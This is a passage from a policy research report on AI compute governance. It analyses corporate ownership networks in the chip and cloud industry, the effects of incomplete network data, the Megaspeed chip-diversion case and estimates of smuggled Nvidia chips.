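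For compute controls, the objection seems decisive even if the funds have all the influence Glattfelder and Battiston suspect. A fund manager can help remove a director of Nvidia, but it can't tell Nvidia's sales staff to refuse a customer. To work through shareholders, a government would have to persuade several fund companies to press for something it could simply order Nvidia to do.

The 2019 paper is more encouraging about stability. It covers six annual snapshots from 2007 to 2012 and defines the super-entity slightly differently, as the most influential 5% of the core. This group had between 101 and 150 members each year. Seventy of them, or 47% to 69% of any year's members, were in it every year, despite a financial crisis in which Lehman Brothers (34th in the 2007 ranking) collapsed. The group's influence fell in 2008 and then held fairly steady. A rule covering the group as a whole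 would have stayed relevant over this period, but a list of its members would have needed regular revision.

### Who owns the data centres

Large data centres have several kinds of owner. Google and Meta own many of theirs. Property companies such as Digital Realty lease space to many tenants, and infrastructure funds buy whole operators. The OECD lists a $40 billion deal from October 2025 in which a group including BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned, one of the biggest operators. Sovereign money is also involved through another of the buyers, MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala founded with the AI company G42.

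The Aligned deal makes a chip designer, a cloud provider and a state-backed investor co-owners of the same data centres. On a network map, it adds several edges between firms that already had many. But Aligned rents out its data centres, so the list of owners doesn't show whose chips are in the buildings or who uses them.

Ownership records are especially misleading when a data centre belongs to a separate project company, which developers often set up so that lenders can finance a single site on its own. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, in which funds managed by Blue Owl, a New York asset manager, own 80% and Meta owns 20%. A regulator applying the majority rule would conclude that Blue Owl's funds control Hyperion and that Meta has no control. But Meta is leasing the entire campus and managing the property, so it will decide what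 runs there.

Debt can matter as much as share ownership. Cen and colleagues record that the bank BNP Paribas supported an $830 million loan package for a Mistral data centre in March 2026. Lenders commonly attach conditions to project loans and can sometimes take over a site if the borrower defaults. None of this appears in a database of shareholdings unless the lender also owns shares.

### Stakes among chip, cloud and AI firms

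When firms in the AI supply chain buy minority stakes in one another, the purchase is often part of a larger package, such as a supply contract or joint research, according to the OECD.

| Investor | Company | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scale AI (data labelling) | 49% |
| ASML | Mistral | 11% |
| US government | Intel | 10% |
| OpenAI | AMD | Option to acquire 10% |
| Nvidia | Intel | About 4% |
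| Nvidia | Nebius | 0.5% |

No stake in the table is a majority. Stakes in different companies can't be added together, so the 55% calculation for D rarely applies. Only Intel appears twice, and the US government and Nvidia would together hold just 14% of it.

A minority shareholder's influence depends on the terms of the deal as well as the size of the stake. ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral came with a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, according to the dataset that Cen and colleagues compiled, but the role is only advisory. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI might give it a great deal of influence, or much less if the shares carry limited voting rights.

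Announced stakes can also shrink. The OECD's list includes Nvidia's autumn 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. By February 2026, Cen and colleagues' documents included one report that Nvidia's chief executive had called the figure "never a commitment" and another that the companies were close to a deal for about $20 billion. A map that used the first announcement would have overstated the tie about fivefold.

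Cen and colleagues also searched their data for circular relationships between firms, and describe eight groups. The longest chain starts with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. G42 is a founding partner of MGX, which bought shares in OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and is building a cluster of data centres in the United Arab Emirates with G42.

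The investments in this group run from Microsoft towards OpenAI, and money returns only through a cloud contract, so the circle is not one of ownership. In the other seven groups, too, the listed investments and acquisitions never lead back to the firm where they started. These deals therefore wouldn't put the firms in a core of the kind Vitali and colleagues found, where every member owns part of every other.

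Indirect stakes also shrink quickly along such a chain. Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft owned 10% of G42, G42 owned half of MGX, and MGX owned 1% of OpenAI. Microsoft's indirect stake in OpenAI would be 0.05%, and Glattfelder and Battiston's 2019 method excludes anything below 0.1%. Microsoft's direct dealings with OpenAI matter far more than a stake of that size.

One of the eight groups does contain chains of control. xAI acquired the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Control therefore runs from SpaceX through xAI to X, as it ran from A to C, and a licensing rule can treat all three as one company. Tesla had invested $2 billion in xAI but was due to hold only a small stake in SpaceX. A rule based on majority ownership would therefore leave Tesla out, even though Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX.

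### What an ownership tie lets a regulator do

The Abilene data centre shows that a building's owner can have little direct control over the computing inside it. The joint venture that leases the building to Oracle can enforce the lease, but a landlord normally needs a breach, and possibly a court, to remove a tenant. Oracle owns the chips, so it can suspend OpenAI's access directly.

The firm that can stop a computation fastest sometimes owns no part of the data centre. An owner may hire a contractor to run the site, and the contractor's staff then have the passwords and access to the power supply. They could shut down a hall of servers in minutes. They would normally need the owner's instructions to do so, but a government order could also require it. For an urgent cut-off, a regulator therefore needs a list of operators and the legal authority to give them orders. A list of shareholders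 would be slower to use, because most of them would have to contact someone else.

Ownership ties are more useful when they are being created than afterwards. When Microsoft announced its investment in G42, it said that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board and that a binding agreement gave the US and UAE governments assurances about security. An investor with money to offer can ask for changes that a shareholder with an old minority stake would struggle to get, and a government that has to approve the deal can add its own conditions. But this chance is easy to miss because, as the OECD warns, many AI partnerships fall below the thresholds at which firms must notify competition authorities of a merger.

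Minority stakes might also help firms coordinate. The OECD points out that their governance rights can open channels of communication between rivals, even when the stakes give no control. Firms could use those channels to agree on common checks for suspicious customers, but also to fix prices, which is the OECD's concern. A government that wanted the checks would therefore do better to organise them openly.

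Ownership records are probably most useful for establishing which country's rules apply to a company. A cloud firm registered in Singapore may look independent until somebody traces its shares to a parent in China. The disputed ownership of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, raises the same question. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the parent could switch anything off. But the records have to be complete, and often they aren't. Glattfelder and Battiston found that in every year they studied, 17% to 19% of the revenue in their network had no identified owner because shareholders were missing from the data.

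## Evidence from studies of incomplete and hidden network data

Every network discussed so far has gaps, and how much they matter depends on why the ties are missing. Some are missing more or less at random, for instance because of typing errors. Others are missing because of how researchers gathered the data, as with Cen and colleagues' searches, which started from 36 mostly famous names. Some firms also hide ties on purpose. Most published simulations cover random gaps, which probably do the least harm to a search for a core.

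### Ties missing at random

The usual experiment treats a real network as complete, damages it, and checks how much the results change. Martin and Niemeyer (2017), in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*, did this with four networks of 62 to 1,788 nodes, 500 times for each kind of damage. They compared pairs of nodes and measured how often the one that looked more central in the damaged network was also more central in the original, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

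| Damage | Ranking by degree | Ranking by betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of edges missing | 98–99% | 91–96% |
| 30% of edges missing | 93–97% | 83–91% |
| 30% of nodes missing | 94–97% | 83–92% |
| 10% false edges added | 98–99% | 81–92% |
| 30% false edges added | 94–96% | 76–86% |

Degree is robust to errors in network data. Betweenness is less robust, especially to false edges, because a single false edge can create a shortcut across the whole network. A map of compute deals will contain some false edges, since companies announce deals that never happen.

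These scores make the rankings look slightly more reliable than they are. They leave out pairs with equal values and barely reflect which node ranks first. In Martin and Niemeyer's five-node example, the score is still 5/6 after half the edges are removed, but a different node ranks first.

*Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) also compared the top five nodes, using 16 measures and 113 networks. With 30% of links deleted, the ranking by degree had an average correlation of at least 0.78 with the original. Ranking nodes by the highest k-core they belong to also gave similar overall rankings after deletions, but the set of top-ranked nodes, which form the core, changed a lot, probably because that set is often large and shrinks as links disappear. Adding links hardly changed it. An incomplete map may therefore show a core that is too small.

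For example, suppose a dataset of the four-hub market omits two of the six ties between hubs. In 12 of the 15 possible cases, the two missing ties share a hub, and that hub drops out of the highest k-core. It still has six ties, far more than any customer, so the ranking by degree still appears correct.

Most of Shvydun's networks have fewer than 100 nodes, and 44% of them link film characters. They do resemble supply networks in one useful way, since in about 91% of them well-connected nodes tend to have ties to poorly connected ones. *Reconstructing supply networks* (Mungo, Brintrup and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in supply networks.

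Neither set of simulations includes the rich-club ratio, but random loss of ties should leave it about the same. If a share q of all ties disappears at random, the number of ties among a fixed group of hubs falls to about (1 − q) of its true value. In scrambled networks, the expected number of ties between two hubs is roughly the product of their degrees divided by the total number of tie-ends. Both degrees and the total also fall to about (1 − q) of their true values, so the expected number falls to about (1 − q)² / (1 − q) = 1 − q of its former value, the same share as the observed number.

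That is reassuring for large networks, but results for small clubs depend heavily on which ties happen to be missing. If 30% of ties are missing at random, there is only a 12% chance that the data include all six ties in the four-hub club.

### Ties missing because of the method

Zhou and Mondragon, in *The missing links in the BGP-based AS connectivity maps*, compared two maps of the Internet from the same day in May 2001. One used only routing tables from a single server. The other also used public routing registries and network operators' troubleshooting pages. The maps had almost the same number of nodes, and their biggest hubs had almost the same number of links. But the fuller map had 40% more links overall, and most of the additional ones ran between well-connected nodes.

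In the fuller map, the top 1% of systems had 32% of their possible links to one another, or roughly 2,100 links. In the less complete map, they had only 17%, or roughly 1,060. Zhou and Mondragon suggest that the missing links were mostly backup routes, which routing tables often don't show. A compute map could similarly miss standby agreements between cloud providers, because these may not involve any transfer of chips or money until something goes wrong.

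Those percentages are raw coefficients, and adding links also raises the number expected by chance. The neutral network in the earlier example has 100 ties between hubs, 200 between a hub and a small firm, and 100 between small firms. If half of the ties between hubs are secret, 350 ties remain visible and hubs hold 300 of the 700 tie-ends. The number of ties expected between hubs by chance is then 300² / (4 × 350), or about 64. Only 50 are visible, so the ratio is 0.78, and hubs appear to have fewer ties to one another than chance would predict.

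Which firms are missing also matters. Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017), in *Network sampling coverage II*, found larger errors when the missing nodes were central. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) found that rankings of the remaining nodes were more reliable when the missing nodes came from one community than when they were scattered, except for betweenness in networks with a few very large hubs. So a map that omits most Chinese firms might still give a reasonably good ranking of American ones, but it couldn't show whether Chinese firms form a rich club of their own.

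Ecologists have a similar problem when they map a food web outward from a few chosen species. *Revealing biases in the sampling of ecological interaction networks* simulated this using 50 starting points in a network with 16 modules, or clusters. When the starting points came from preferred modules, the sampling could miss whole modules. Adding more American starting points to a compute map could also leave whole clusters unseen.

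Asking both sides about each tie reduces the error from missing data. Kossinets (2006), in *Effects of missing data in social networks*, gives a seven-person example in which leaving one person out of the study cuts the average number of ties by about a quarter. If three people are in the study but don't answer, the average falls by less than 15%, because the others mention them. A regulator that requires reports from both buyers and sellers can recover a silent firm's ties in the same way, unless the firm on the other side is also silent.

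### One company under several names

A company often consists of many legal entities, so researchers have to decide which ones to count together. In *The Effects of Data Quality on the Analysis of Corporate Board Interlock Networks*, Garcia-Bernardo and Takes (2016) studied this choice using Swedish firms in Orbis, the database that Vitali and colleagues used. They treated two firms as tied if they shared a director. They first merged firms that had identical boards and the same controlling owner (or none recorded), then merged firms that had similar boards and similar positions in the network.

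The network shrank from 94,496 firms to 50,733, and the average number of ties per firm fell from 22.2 to 5.5. Most of the original ties were between firms in the same corporate group. Ten subsidiaries with the same board have all 45 possible ties, so they look like a fully connected club even though they are one company.

Duplicates can also make a real group look less tightly connected. Diesner, Evans and Kim, in *Impact of Entity Disambiguation Errors on Social Network Properties*, studied emails from the energy company Enron, whose chairman, Kenneth Lay, had 26 addresses. In a network limited to Enron's own addresses, further merging and cleaning cut the number of nodes from 20,332 to 15,526 and raised the density by about half. The Swedish case differs because subsidiaries with shared directors have ties to one another, whereas Lay had little reason to send emails between his own addresses.

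Lay was still easy to find in the raw data because one of his addresses had enough of his contacts to rank second by degree. A hub is much harder to spot when its ties are split evenly among several addresses.

Merging records of different people can also distort a network. Diesner and colleagues also identified medical researchers by surname and first initial, a common shortcut, which reduced 258,971 authors to 182,421. Composites such as "Wang, J" displaced all five of the best-connected authors in the accurate data from the top five. Companies with similar names, or with several English spellings, could produce the same error in a compute map.

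### What databases and registers cover

Orbis is more complete for large firms than for small ones. When Garcia-Bernardo and Takes examined its 160 million active companies in 2015, the average Mexican firm appeared larger than the average American one, because many small Mexican firms were missing. Coverage of Norway, Sweden and Finland was very good, but many small firms were missing from the data for Germany, Poland and the Netherlands.

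North America is an exception to the rule that richer countries have better data. *Where is the global corporate elite?* (2016) rates the quality of its data there as only moderate and warns that its results may understate the role of the United States, where the five largest owners of AI chips have their headquarters.

*Centrality in the Global Network of Corporate Control* (2016) found a low error rate for most larger firms. In a student thesis, Lucchese introduced 15 kinds of data fault into six networks and found that the networks stayed very similar to the originals under most of them. Orbis is probably good enough to identify Microsoft's main subsidiaries, but it is less reliable for a small, newly formed company that holds a single data centre.

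Government registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, could fill some of these gaps, but their coverage and access are patchy. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to its register, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. Britain's register remains public, but the European Union's top court struck down general public access to EU registers in 2022. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists, and member states had until July 2026 to write those rules into national law.

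Even a complete register would leave out much of the information relevant to compute controls. Registers typically list people who hold more than about 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who control it in some other way. All but one of the stakes among chip, cloud and AI firms in the previous section's table are smaller than that. Registers also don't record who rents the chips.

### A hub that disappears

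If one of the four hubs in the earlier market appears in the register as four unrelated firms, its eight ties are split among them, two each. An analyst who counts only firms with more than five ties then finds a club of three.

| | True network | Network in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with more than five ties | 4 | 3 |
| φ | 1 | 1 |
| Rich-club ratio | 1 | About 1.16 |
| Enrichment | 1.4 | 1.04 |
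| Customers that buy from the club | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The three visible hubs are still all linked to one another, so φ is still 1 and does not reveal that a hub is missing. The normalised ratio becomes misleading because it rises. Every scrambled version of the true network also links all the hubs, so the ratio there is 1. With one hub hidden, some scrambled versions no longer link all of the other three. The average φ across the scrambled versions falls to about 0.86, which raises the ratio to about 1.16 (1/0.86) and makes an ordinary result look like evidence of a rich club.

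Enrichment, the measure that Ramirez and colleagues added, does fall. But the analyst has only the second column, and 1.04 is an ordinary value. A rule for firms with more than five ties would then miss a quarter of the customers, and the analyst would have no reason from the network measures to look for them.

Garcia-Bernardo and Takes's method would merge the four firms back into one if they had the same directors and the same recorded owner. This works for subsidiaries that exist for tax or administrative reasons, but it is much less likely to work when somebody wants the firms to look unrelated.

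### What reconstruction can recover

Researchers have developed ways to fill in missing parts of supply networks, partly because real data are scarce. Mungo and colleagues calculate that the existing datasets together include fewer than 3 million of the world's roughly 300 million firms. The best come from value-added tax records, which can cover nearly every transaction between firms in a country, but the United States has no such tax. Most complete datasets are also national, and *Multi-scale reconstruction of large supply networks* (2024) notes that researchers cannot easily share or combine them.

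One approach, link prediction, trains a program on pairs of firms with known links. The program learns which features, such as products, size and location, make a link likely, and then scores other pairs. This is difficult because almost all pairs have no link. Iyetomi and colleagues' electronics network has 15,292 firms and 27,751 of about 234 million possible links, so a program that predicted no links at all would be right 99.99% of the time.

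A much better program might find 90% of the real links and wrongly flag only 1% of the other pairs. It would score about 0.95 on the most common test, the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On this network, it would find about 25,000 real links but also flag 2.3 million false ones, so an investigator would have to check about 94 false leads for every real link.

Many of these programs also treat each tie as independent of the others, although a firm that already has a supplier for a key input is less likely to have a second. And they assume that missing ties resemble known ones. This is reasonable for ties left out by accident, but much less so for ties that firms hide, since a firm hiding a tie will usually try to make it look unlikely.

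Maximum-entropy methods start instead from each firm's total sales and purchases, and spread them as evenly as the known facts allow. If two sellers have sales of 60 and 40, and two buyers have purchases of 70 and 30, the method estimates that the larger seller sold 42 to the larger buyer and 18 to the smaller. The true figures might be 60 and 0. *Reconstructing firm-level input-output networks from partial information* (Bacilieri and Austudillo-Estevez, 2023) starts from data on which firms traded and uses financial statements to estimate how much. Quantities that depend on a firm's number of customers were harder to recover.

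A network reconstructed only from each firm's totals can't be used to search for a rich club, because it is essentially a null model. Comparing it with a null model will give a ratio near 1 whatever the real network looks like. Reconstruction is more promising for finding chokepoints. Mungo and colleagues suggest that estimating how far output would fall if a firm disappeared may require getting only a few key links right.

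Researchers can also combine several unreliable sources. *Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (Newman, 2018) gives a general method for this. A simpler calculation, which ecologists use to count animals, shows the idea. Suppose newspapers report 60 supply ties and company filings report 50, with 30 appearing in both. The filings contain half of the newspapers' ties, so they presumably contain half of all ties, and the total is 100. Together the two sources report 80 different ties, so about 20 are missing from both.

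This only works if the sources are independent. If journalists get most of their stories from the filings, the overlap might be 45. The same calculation would then estimate a total of 67 ties, with only two missing. *Estimating Network Spillovers under Dense Measurement Error* (2026) warns that errors in economic networks are often correlated in this way, and that standard corrections may then not be enough. A tie that firms hide from everyone appears in no source, so it never enters the calculation.

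### Checks for a sound study

A study of the compute network should report its rich-club ratio under several null models, including the one suggested earlier for Cen and colleagues' data and one that allows for the size of each tie. Csermely and colleagues warn, however, that a null model with too many constraints loses power and can make the argument circular. The Swedish example is a good reason to run the analysis with subsidiaries both merged and unmerged.

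Next, the researchers should delete some of their own data and repeat the analysis. Martin and Niemeyer assume what share of the ties is missing, delete the same share from the observed network, and treat the resulting change as an estimate of the error already present. This assumes that the incomplete network responds to deletions much as the complete one would. The method worked in many cases in their tests on real networks, while adding random ties to replace the missing ones rarely did. For compute, researchers should start with random deletion, but it would be more informative to delete ties between hubs, remove one country's firms, and split each large firm in turn into several small ones. If one such split changes the core's membership, the core should not be used as the basis for a rule.

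None of this can reveal a firm that is hiding, so the study also needs a source that doesn't depend on firms' own reports. Power use is probably the best one. For example, the register might list four small operators with 2,500 H100-equivalents each, which would draw about 2.5 megawatts apiece. If grid records show that all four share one 10-megawatt connection, they may be a single operator or unrelated tenants of the same landlord, so somebody would have to check.

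Customs records are a weaker test. They could show more servers entering a country than its known operators report, but the product codes are broad, and tariffs give traders a reason to misdescribe what they ship.

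## Evidence from investigations: Megaspeed and other suspected chip diversion

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, grew its assets from about $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024. Bloomberg later called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and US investigators suspect that some of its chips went to China. The company denies this, and nobody has proved it. Even so, public records cover much of the company's rise, and they show how fast a hub can appear and how much outsiders could have known at the time.

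### A hub that appeared within two years

Megaspeed registered in 2015 as 7Road International, a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, according to business filings summarised in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed that October, owned all of Megaspeed by the end of November.

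Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, looked up both companies in the Singapore register three years later. They had the same sole director and the same company secretary. Since April 2026 Swiftdata had used an address that an interior design firm says it alone has occupied for more than four years. The firm's co-founder said he did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed, and that someone must have used the address without his knowledge.

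Garcia-Bernardo and Takes merged Swedish companies that had the same directors, and a similar rule would correctly join Swiftdata to Megaspeed. But a rule that also matched addresses and company secretaries would add the interior design firm, which has the same secretary.

Megaspeed's accounts show that its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to almost $3 billion in the same year that its assets grew, so loans, supplier credit or advance payments from customers must have funded nearly all of the growth. Whoever provided that funding presumably knew more about the company than the register shows. Auditors gave the accounts a clean opinion, which is mild evidence in Megaspeed's favour, since auditors are supposed to check that assets exist. But Megaspeed had not published accounts for 2025 when Liang wrote, and many of its chips may have arrived that year.

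A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the dates of the US inquiry. Together with the other records, these dates roughly indicate who could have known what and when.

| Date | Event | When outsiders could know |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | New name and new owner | Soon afterwards, from the register |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata becomes sole owner | Soon afterwards, from the register |
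| 2024 | Assets grow about 90-fold | Once Megaspeed filed its 2024 accounts |
| 2024 | US Commerce Department opens an inquiry | October 2025, from press reports |
| June 2025 | US agents inspect Megaspeed, and Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list | December 2025 for the inspection, November 2026 for official confirmation of the "no sell" listing |
| 2023 to November 2025 | Imports of at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | December 2025, from customs records |
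| 23 November 2026 | Entity List addition | The same day |

In 2023 an analyst would have seen Megaspeed only as a small company with a new name and a new owner, which is not unusual. Its growth in 2024 was unusual, but CoreWeave had also grown very quickly. Another little-known company, Aolani Cloud, had about $100 million of hardware when it planned to deploy 36,000 B200 chips worth $2.5 billion for ByteDance, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Such deals were generally lawful at the time. A regulator who flagged every fast-growing cloud company would have flagged Megaspeed and many ordinary businesses.

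The network measures described earlier would probably have missed Megaspeed. It placed very large orders but, as far as anyone has reported, had few suppliers and few large customers, so it would rank low by number of ties. According to customs records, it imported about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwell chips. Counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents and each of the others as one gives about 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A measure weighted by number of chips would pick up a firm of that size, provided the firm was in the dataset.

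### The 50,000 chips that inspectors did not see

According to Thairath Online, the $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, which used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That is 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed imported, a shortfall of 37%. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials had become interested in Megaspeed because of a similar mismatch between the chips it imported and the data-centre capacity it had disclosed.

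Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could other causes, such as chips sitting in storage while a data centre is built, or customs records counting a server twice when it enters Malaysia and then moves to Indonesia. According to Crypto News Navigator, an Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the gap.

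Nvidia has publicly defended Megaspeed. In The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, from October 2025, a spokesman said Nvidia's staff had found "no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's "no sell" list for about four months. The listing doesn't contradict the spokesman's statement, since a seller may stop shipments as a precaution during an inquiry. But anyone relying on Nvidia's public statements would have underestimated how seriously it took the case.

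The two sides also disagree about who owns Megaspeed. Nvidia's compliance team concluded that it belonged to a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of ultimate beneficial owners who may have ties to China. Nvidia's finding could be accurate for the registered shareholders without establishing who the beneficial owners are.

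### What each side says

In the strongest official action so far, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. The outlet also found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

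Megaspeed's main defence is that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia all reviewed its operations over six months and found no evidence of violations. It made this claim in a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The US departments have not endorsed that account, and their joint statement describes a continuing criminal investigation led by the Justice Department. Inspectors also learn little about the other 50,000 chips by finding 86,000 in place.

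In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Because the company under suspicion is paying for the census, the result would be far more convincing if the firm matched serial numbers with the sellers' records and let the US government repeat part of the count.

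Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but does act against companies that break its own laws. Its police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of Singapore law. In AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says the investigation continues and that Singapore is in discussions with US authorities. The two governments are therefore looking at the same company for different offences. Singapore might act on evidence that Megaspeed misled a supplier even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia, but if a chip reached China without any deception, that might matter only to the United States.

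The list of seven companies illustrates the problem of entity resolution, because the seven may really be one business and a subsidiary of one of its customers. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule, notes that two of the Malaysian companies list the same three addresses, and that a third lists the unit next door to one of them. Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies share an old name as an alias. The rule does not specify the ownership links between the companies. According to press reports, the seventh company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that it ever diverted restricted chips.

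### How long it took

At least 17 months passed between the on-site check and the Entity List addition. Part of the delay has an ordinary explanation. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and prosecutors often want time to gather evidence before a suspect's business changes. The official timeline appeared only in November 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to the case.

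Bain Capital's Asian data-centre company acted faster than the regulator. By February 2026 it had replaced Megaspeed as a tenant and given all 68.4 megawatts of its planned capacity to Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports this, citing a letter the data-centre company sent its lenders. At roughly one megawatt per thousand H100s, that capacity could support about 68,000 of them. A network map drawn in 2025 would have shown Megaspeed in a position that an American company held a few months later.

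By the time of the listing, Megaspeed's customers had already lost a supplier and its landlord had found a new tenant, even though Megaspeed may not have diverted any chips. If it did, the listing came too late to stop those shipments.

### Cases that have reached the courts

The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations since the start of the Trump administration, with alleged shipments worth billions of dollars. The largest involves Supermicro servers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder, whom they accuse of planning a scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, according to Fortune (2026).

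Even an indictment leaves the quantity of diverted hardware uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, although they say most of the front company's orders went there. They also say the company had no capacity to store or use that many servers. A similar mismatch drew attention to Megaspeed, which appears to be an unrelated company. In both cases, comparing purchases with the available space and power was more informative than the ownership records.

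The Hao Global case is much smaller but better established, because it led to a plea deal. Epoch AI draws on that deal for its figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Singapore authorities also arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

The suppliers are easier to watch than the buyers. Press reports cited by Epoch AI indicate that Megaspeed bought from Nvidia directly and from Aivres, a server company. Aolani also planned to buy its 36,000 chips from Aivres. A regulator who saw Aivres's order book would have noticed both companies as soon as they placed large orders, long before either filed accounts. This gives some support to controls built around a stable group of upstream firms, even when the firms further down change.

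But those upstream firms have to be reliable. The Supermicro case concerns people inside a major server maker, and Aivres is partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese server group with several subsidiaries on the Entity List. According to Asia Times, Inspur held 33% of Aivres in November 2025, which is below the 50% threshold for the US ownership rule.

The buyers at the end of the route are scattered. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found a network of 374 organisations, including military units, universities, state companies and commercial intermediaries. A government could not supervise that many organisations in a country that does not recognise its rules, though it might be able to work with a handful of server makers.

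### Estimating the chips nobody caught

Public documents account for only a tiny part of the suspected trade. C4ADS searched Chinese government records for half a year and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025. Megaspeed's 50,000 unseen chips would be worth about $1.7 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 100 times the two C4ADS figures combined. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, so researchers have to estimate the rest.

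Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate for 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, using what sellers had told journalists. The result was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

The range is that wide because both inputs are guesses. Epoch AI, which reuses the approach, puts the number of sellers in 2024 between 38 and 150 and sales per seller between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Grunewald and Fist's range is narrower because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

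Epoch AI also uses a second method, which estimates total diversion from known allegations. Its table of suspected diversions adds up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts the two largest cases, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's unseen chips. It then subtracts about 20% for allegations that may be wrong and divides the result by the share of all diversion that it thinks has come to light.

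Nearly all the spread in Epoch AI's estimate could come from the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light. Its full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. A rough calculation that varies only the detection rate gives a similar range. Taking the middle of the range for the two big cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which the 20% discount reduces to 152,000. If a quarter of all diversion has come to light, the total is about 610,000. If only a tenth has, the total is 1.5 million, and if four-fifths has, it is 190,000.

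Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but not strong evidence. Dividing by this rate also magnifies errors in the number of alleged chips. Each alleged chip adds about 3.2 chips to the total (0.8 divided by 0.25), so counting all of Megaspeed's unseen chips as diverted, instead of none, would raise the estimate by about 355,000 H100-equivalents.

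| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | Sellers × sales per seller | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI, known cases | Through 2025 | Allegations ÷ detection rate | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, grey market | Through 2025 | Sellers × sales per seller | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
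| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | Weighted blend of the two | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between Epoch AI's two methods is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. Five cases appear in both because the same reporting covered how the chips left and who sold them. The grey-market method also takes its main assumptions from Grunewald and Fist, so it can't confirm their estimate.

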